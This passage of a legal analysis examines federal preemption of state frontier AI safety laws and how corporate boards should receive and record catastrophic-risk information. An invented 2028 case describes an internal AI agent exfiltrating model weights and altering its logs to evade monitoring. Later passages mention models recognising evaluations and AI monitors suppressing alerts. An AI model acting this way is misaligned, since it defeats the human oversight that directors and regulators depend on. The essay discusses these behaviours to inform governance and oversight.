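The July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets.

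The bill may not preempt everything in those laws. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", but this argument is weak because the bill also bars states from enforcing laws and its sponsors had SB 53 in mind. California has a better argument for keeping the duty to follow a framework, because the bill's first area is the disclosure of safety policies and test results, not whether a developer follows those policies. On the middle reading of SB 53, the requirement that developers keep their promises might therefore survive. On the narrow reading, the bill would preempt nearly all of the act's safety provisions.

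SB 53's rule that directors must see staff disclosures every quarter might survive too, because the information stays inside the company. But a developer could argue that the federal bill covers disclosure to any "other person", which might include a director.

### What the state laws provide about federal law

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause adds little, because the Constitution would have the same effect without it. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but federal law could preempt it to the same extent. Under both acts, if one provision is held invalid, the others remain in force.

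Under another clause, which could matter sooner, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency, according to AGORA's copy of the act. If a defense contract forbade a company to reveal that a model existed, the company could not publish a transparency report on it. A contract that only made reporting inconvenient would not strictly conflict with the act.

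Both states can also accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own. The standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The process has three steps:

1. The state agency adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A developer declares to the agency that it will comply with that standard instead.
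3. The developer counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as far as it meets the federal standard, but failing to meet it violates the state act.

The New York State Assembly text also requires the developer to send the state a copy of any report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The option does not affect the duty to write and follow a framework.

Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but if California designated a federal guidance document and a developer chose to follow it, the developer would break state law by missing the document's reporting deadline. The developer's directors would therefore have a legal-compliance risk to oversee, even though Congress had not enacted the deadline.

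### When directors may rely on a lawyer's advice

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's advice. They must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. The section does not protect officers, and it does not protect the company from the state's penalty.

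A lawyer might tell the board that SB 53 is invalid, or only that a court may find it invalid. Directors who skip a promised test after hearing only the second advice know that the law probably still binds the company. They are close to the board in Laster's Walmart opinion that goes ahead because the regulators are too busy to act. Directors who honestly accept a careful opinion that the law is invalid have a much better defense, because they do not intend to break a binding law.

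The credibility of that defense depends on what has happened in Washington and in the courts. In the table, a developer has skipped a test that it promised in its framework.

| Situation | Is there a compliance duty? | What happens to past breaches? | Can directors rely on advice that the state law is invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials threaten the state law | Yes | The state can seek penalties | Rarely |
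| A suit against the law is pending | Yes | The state can seek penalties unless the court finds the law invalid | Sometimes, if the opinion is careful and they believe it |
| A court blocks enforcement | The law remains, but the state cannot enforce it against companies the order protects | Penalties wait for the final ruling | Usually, while the order lasts |
| A federal statute replaces the state duties | Yes, under federal law | Uncertain unless Congress settles it | Yes for duties clearly displaced, but not for the federal ones |

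A threat of federal preemption does not change the law. An opinion that Trump's order repealed SB 53 would be so plainly wrong that directors would struggle to show they believed it. They could honestly object on constitutional grounds, such as xAI's claim about compelled speech, but their company's conduct might undermine that objection. For example, OpenAI's directors could hardly claim they thought SB 53 was void after the company asked California to strengthen it.

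Filing a suit does not suspend a law. A company that doubts SB 53 is valid can keep obeying it while asking a court for an injunction. A board that secretly disobeyed it instead would appear to doubt its own legal argument.

An injunction gives directors much better protection, but it may not cover their company. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court generally limited federal injunctions to the relief the plaintiffs need, so an order that xAI won might not protect Anthropic. A preliminary injunction is also temporary. If an appeals court reversed it, the state might seek penalties for tests the company had skipped in the meantime, and individual justices disagreed in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) about whether a state may do that. The company could owe a penalty even though its directors had relied on the injunction in good faith.

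The effect on past breaches depends on whether a court finds the state law invalid or Congress replaces it. If SB 53 had been unconstitutional from the start, the company would never have broken a binding law. Shareholders could still argue that directors who thought the law was valid had meant to break it, but there would be no fine to recover. A replacement statute normally applies only from its effective date, because courts presume that Congress does not change the consequences of past conduct unless it clearly says so. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from "enforcing" their laws and does not mention old violations, so a developer could argue that even pending penalty suits must end.

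A derivative suit over the old breach would probably survive, because it rests on corporate law and the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. Directors who knowingly broke a valid law in 2026 acted disloyally at the time, and an act of Congress in 2027 would not change that.

### A federal law that replaces the duties or leaves a gap

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would give boards more to oversee than SB 53 does. Large developers would still have to publish and follow a framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The $270 million maximum for the developer that left three models untested for 90 days is hard to justify under SB 53, but it would be much easier to reach under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general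 who opted in could also enforce these duties.

The bill's incident definition also drops the requirement that loss of control or theft of model weights result in death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither state act contains such a test. A verifier who reported that a model had failed the test would be warning directors about the danger itself, whatever the company had promised. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully directed a violation of that order, possibly including a director, could go to prison for up to ten years.

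Even this bill could leave gaps. It counts a developer as large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million would have a framework duty under SB 53 but not under the bill. Preemption could also take effect before the federal minimum requirements exist, because regulators would have 180 days to write them and the preemption section sets no later start date.

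A bare moratorium, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would leave a much larger gap because it would block state safety duties without creating federal ones. Catastrophic risk would then largely become a business risk again. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to comply with Article 55, and California might still be able to pursue unsafe testing under its general laws, depending on the moratorium's exceptions.

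A moratorium might also be temporary. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so SB 53 could bind developers again when a three-year federal law expired. Under Trahan's new approach, a stricter state law would continue to bind them, and boards would have to oversee compliance with both state and federal law. Her published summary leaves open who would decide which law is stricter.

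### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms address directors more directly than SB 53's framework duty does. But the accord creates no statutory duty and cannot preempt state law, because Congress did not enact it, no agency adopted it as a rule, and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

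A company that signed the accord but never formed the committee would violate SB 53 only if it had promised in its framework to form the committee or had falsely told the public that the committee was overseeing catastrophic risk.

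## What boards would need to receive, decide and record

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to have a board committee, but someone must still decide what it will read and which decisions it must pass to the full board. The frontier AI statutes specify very little of this. Most of a board's work on catastrophic risk would come from Delaware's oversight duty, which leaves the design of the reporting system largely to the directors.

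### What the law requires and what is good practice

The only information that SB 53 requires a company to give its directors is the disclosures safety staff make through its anonymous process, together with the company's responses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the duty as sharing summaries, but the Labor Code text that Counsel Stack reproduces refers to "the disclosures and responses". Sending the originals is safer, because a manager who summarizes a complaint about his own team may soften it. New York's act requires no report to directors, and the EU's Code of Practice lets an independent council take the place of a board committee.

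The oversight duty also requires the board to have a way of learning whether the company keeps the commitments in its framework. Frontier models are usually a large developer's main product, so following the framework is probably mission-critical. The duty does not prescribe a particular committee, timetable or form of report.

Anything more specific is good practice. A board can act in good faith without a dedicated safety committee or quarterly test results, so a shareholder who merely lists recommended practices the board did not adopt has not shown disloyalty. The practices matter mainly as evidence, because a board that follows hardly any of them will struggle to show that it tried.

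### A board paper for each obligation

Stanford Law School recommends that boards have management produce a single "governance pack" on self-improving AI, covering the system's design, logs, human approval, incident plans and SB 53 reporting. The pack would give directors a useful overview, but a large developer would also need separate papers for release decisions, staff complaints and New York filings, because these come up at different times and need different readers.

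The table shows one workable arrangement for a developer whose board has a safety committee and an audit committee. The state laws set only one interval for informing directors, which is at least quarterly for staff disclosures. The other intervals are suggestions, though some follow the company's own deadlines for publishing documents or reporting to regulators.

| Obligation | Board paper | Who prepares it | Who takes it | How often | What the minutes should show |
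|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting and changing the framework | The full text, each change and the reason for it, and the draft public justification | Chief safety officer and general counsel | Safety committee, then full board | Yearly, and before any material change | The actual reason for each change, and that it matches the published one |
| Deployment and extensive internal use | Test results, any promised step not yet complete, and staff objections | Chief safety officer | Safety committee; full board if a model reaches a danger threshold or a promise is in doubt | Before each decision | Who decided, on what evidence and with what conditions |
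| Internal-use summaries | The summary for the state and the assessment behind it | Chief safety officer | Safety committee | Quarterly | That members compared the two documents |
| Staff disclosures | The disclosures and the company's responses | General counsel, or outside counsel if a disclosure concerns the legal department | Full board, except any director accused of wrongdoing | At least quarterly, and sooner if serious | What directors asked for, and by when |
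| Incidents | The facts, the safeguard that failed, and the reasons for reporting or not reporting | Chief safety officer and general counsel | Safety committee chair at once; full board if serious | Within a day, with a full list each quarter | When directors learned of the incident, what they ordered, and who checked the fix |
| Accuracy of public statements | The company's main safety claims, with the evidence for each | General counsel | Audit committee | Quarterly, and before each release | Which claims lacked support, and how the company corrected them |
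| New York's filing | Confirmation that the statement is current | Corporate secretary | Audit committee | Yearly, and when ownership or other details change | The filing and renewal dates |
| EU duties | The Model Report or other proof of compliance, and correspondence with the AI Office | Head of EU compliance | Safety committee | Before each EU release, and when the risk assessment materially changes | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change that view |
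| Audits | The auditor's full report and management's reply | Auditor and general counsel | Audit committee, partly without management present | Yearly | An owner and a deadline for each failing |

Because the reporting rules have gaps, the list of incidents should include events the company decided not to report to a regulator.

The internal-use summaries also deserve more attention than their length suggests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for models used inside the company, leaving only confidential summaries for the state. Directors are therefore among the few people outside management who can check whether a summary leaves out something important.

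Before a dispute arises, a board should also decide who can pause a launch, what must change before it resumes and who can override the pause, as Sharma (2026) recommends in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who overrides the pause would have to record the reasons before the release. This is good advice, but a board cannot give an executive the power to override a promise in the company's published framework.

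### A year at an invented developer

Suppose a Delaware company called Tarnwick sells its models in the United States and Europe and has signed the EU Code. The year is 2028, when Illinois's audit duty is due to be in force, and Congress has not displaced the state laws. In its framework, Tarnwick promises to have outsiders test its models before every release and to log its AI agents' actions in records the agents cannot alter. The board has four regular meetings a year, and its safety committee meets every month.

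| 2028 | What happens | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Directors carry out the yearly framework review and discuss the year's two planned releases. The company hires an auditor. | Full board; audit committee for the auditor |
| March 14 | The first model's results are below every danger threshold, and the outside tests are complete. | Safety committee reviews the results; chief executive approves the release |
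| May 11 | Directors read an anonymous disclosure from April, which alleges that agents can edit their own logs. | Full board |
| June 14 | Staff discover that an agent used inside the company has copied the first model's weights to an outside server and altered the logs to hide this. | Safety committee chair that day; full board on June 15 |
| August 10 | Directors review the investigation and the cost of delaying the second model. | Full board |
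| September 26 | The second model reaches a cybersecurity threshold, and the outside testers ask for three more weeks. | Safety committee; full board on September 28 |
| November 9 | The auditor reports that the logs did not comply with the framework from January to June. | Audit committee, then full board |
| December | The New York statement is due for renewal. | Corporate secretary, who confirms the renewal to the audit committee |

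The board faces its hardest decision in May. If the disclosure is accurate, Tarnwick is already violating its framework, and therefore the law. Management offers to rebuild the logging system by July 31. The directors ask what the company can do immediately, then order it to cut off the affected agents' access to outside networks until the rebuild is complete. They record the order in the minutes, with a date for confirming that it has been carried out.

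Management confirms the order to the safety committee, but an engineering team has overlooked one group of machines, and the June incident begins there. The agent deceived Tarnwick to get around its monitoring. Management concludes that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which makes the incident reportable even though nobody is hurt. Staff find the problem at 10 a.m. on June 14 and already know enough then to reach that conclusion. New York's report is therefore due at 10 a.m. on June 17, the EU Code's on June 19 and California's on June 29. All three deadlines fall before the next regular board meeting, which is 57 days away.

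Management should not wait for the board's permission to file those reports. The directors hold a special meeting to decide whether Tarnwick should keep running its other agents. They suspend every agent that uses the old logging system, although this halts much of the company's research for two weeks. They also ask for the repair to be checked by someone outside the team responsible for the failure.

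A shareholder could argue that the April disclosure was a red flag, since it concerned the same safeguard that failed in June. The May minutes would be the directors' best defense, because they show that the board promptly ordered action to address the danger. If the minutes recorded only that the board had "received" the disclosure, the shareholder would have a much stronger case. The directors would be in the most trouble if they had delayed the repair to protect a launch date, a decision similar to the one alleged at Regions Bank.

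The second release is easier because of a decision the board made in August. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer model how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and executives' pay. Tarnwick's board has seen those figures, so it knows the company can afford the three-week delay the testers want. It moves the launch from October 3 to October 24.

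The full board considers catastrophic risk at six meetings that year, two of them special. It makes the decisions that involve a possible breach of law, a serious incident or a model above a danger threshold, but it doesn't have to study every test result.

### How four developers arrange their boards

OpenAI gives its main safety committee an unusually strong power but places it outside the operating company. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. A 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

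Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a launch, but its approval is not normally the final step. The power to stop a launch also comes too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, which began during testing. To prevent such an attack, the committee would have to use its power to require changes to safety procedures.

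The arrangement complicates reporting because the operating company's directors owe the oversight duty to that company. They cannot assume that the nonprofit's committee has met that duty for them, and they need to see its findings. This is easier because many people sit on both boards. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, so SB 53's rule on staff disclosures would not by itself entitle him to see those disclosures. The California memorandum lets him attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

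Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. The committee's legal power is public, but outsiders cannot tell how often it asks for changes or whether management resists.

Anthropic described its safety and risk committee in the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. The committee helps the board oversee the safety and security of the company's models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate.

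The policy gives directors a definite role in one situation, when a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other developers already create. Sharma explains that the board must explicitly approve such a report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect four of the seven directors. The rule is sensible because competitive pressure makes this argument tempting. A developer could use it to justify almost any release once a rival had released something similar.

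How binding the approval rule is depends on which document contains it. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. If the rule appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would not violate SB 53's framework duty, but Anthropic still could not publicly claim that the board and trust had approved a report they had never seen.

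The trust's power over a particular release is indirect. It can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may undervalue the trust, because it chooses most of the directors, who will read the warnings. But directors who disagree with management about a launch next week cannot rely on the board's membership changing. They would need to use the board's authority over the chief executive.

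Alphabet and Meta have relied on committees with much wider responsibilities. The charter of Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has covered major risks in general, including data privacy, security and regulation. In 2024, Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI oversight to that charter. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils rather than directors reviewed plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A broad committee can satisfy Delaware law, but a shareholder would want to know whether it spent any time on catastrophic risk.

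Meta's audit and risk oversight committee also has a broad charter. Its privacy committee is a better model for AI, because Meta had to create it under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement required independent members, quarterly reports to the committee from an outside assessor, and quarterly certifications of compliance by Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers, who could face penalties for false certifications. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain nothing comparable for catastrophic risk. To give directors a clear duty, a regulator could use similar terms in a settlement with an AI developer.

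### Whether more reporting endangers directors

Directors may worry that these papers will mainly help the people who sue them. A board that reads hundreds of warnings a year will almost certainly have read one that resembles the next disaster. Boeing's shareholders tried to use such warnings as evidence against its directors, and they would have had less evidence if the board had received fewer reports.

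Missing records can also be evidence, which is one reason the objection is weaker than it looks. Hughes v. Hu (2020) concerned Kandi Technologies, an electric vehicle parts maker whose audit committee had heard for years about irregular transactions with related parties. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to accept the mere "trappings of oversight" as a defense, as Stanford Law School recounts. Kandi had told the shareholder who sued that it had no more records to hand over except privileged ones, so the court inferred that discussions missing from the records had not taken place.

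Boeing's board, by contrast, had extensive records to support its defense in 2026. SB 53 also requires that directors receive the staff disclosures, whether or not they want them.

Records that protect directors can still hurt the company. In the Tarnwick example, the May minutes help the board's defense but also show regulators and injured people that the company knew its logs might violate the framework. Involving a lawyer does not guarantee secrecy, because directors who cite legal advice in their defense usually have to reveal it.

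The best minutes are accurate without being transcripts. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) warns that AI note-taking tools can attribute remarks to the wrong person and make directors less candid, and that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain what the tools store. It advises relying on human judgment about what to include. Minutes of a safety decision can omit which director asked which question, but they should record the warning, the decision and the reasons, because the directors would need to prove them.

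### Whether directors can judge technical risk

Most directors cannot examine a model and decide whether it would help someone make a pathogen, and Delaware law does not require them to. Bafus and colleagues conclude that the oversight duty does not require a deep technical understanding of an algorithm, but that a board may not rely passively on a system just because it is automated.

Many of the most useful questions require little technical knowledge. A director can ask whether the company ran every test it promised, whether the testers had enough time and whether anyone on the safety team opposed the release. Blue Bell's directors did not need training in microbiology to ask for listeria test results. A chief executive from another regulated industry may be good at asking such questions. When Anthropic appointed Narasimhan, it emphasized that he had overseen the development and approval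 of more than 35 new medicines.

Directors cannot establish through such questions whether a test was any good. They might learn that a model failed to carry out a cyberattack without realizing that the testers had given it poor tools or too little time. To judge the quality of a test, a safety committee needs at least one member who understands how developers evaluate models, or an adviser with that knowledge who does not report to management. OpenAI's foundation has added this kind of expertise by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who also attends the operating company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

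Expertise also makes it harder for directors to claim that they did not understand a warning. A shareholder could argue, as in Clovis, that an AI researcher on the board must have understood the problem after reading that a model had disabled its monitoring. That is a poor reason to keep experts off the board, because an expert who recognizes the danger and presses management to act has a good defense and may prevent the harm.

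Even an expert board with a complete set of papers cannot be sure that a model is safe. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that models may recognize when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also warned that a model may develop unexpected abilities that staff notice only after release. A board told that a model passed every test therefore cannot rule out that the model behaved well because it recognized the tests, or that the company did not test for the ability that later causes harm.

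Monitoring after release has a similar weakness, especially when developers use AI systems to watch their agents. If an agent suppresses an alert, the next report to the board will omit the incident. Bafus and colleagues argue that directors who rely on an AI monitoring system may have to act on evidence that it is failing to report problems. They suggest comparing its alerts with concerns from auditors, regulators and ordinary internal controls. An AI developer could also stage harmless violations to test its monitors, and tell the board how many they missed.

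The oversight duty gives directors a reason to record the limits of what they heard, though it does not make them guarantee that any of this will work. "The tests found no dangerous capability, but the model may have recognized that it was being tested" is a more accurate minute than "the board confirmed that the model is safe". Directors who have approved the more accurate minute are also less likely to let the company publish a claim that the model is safe.
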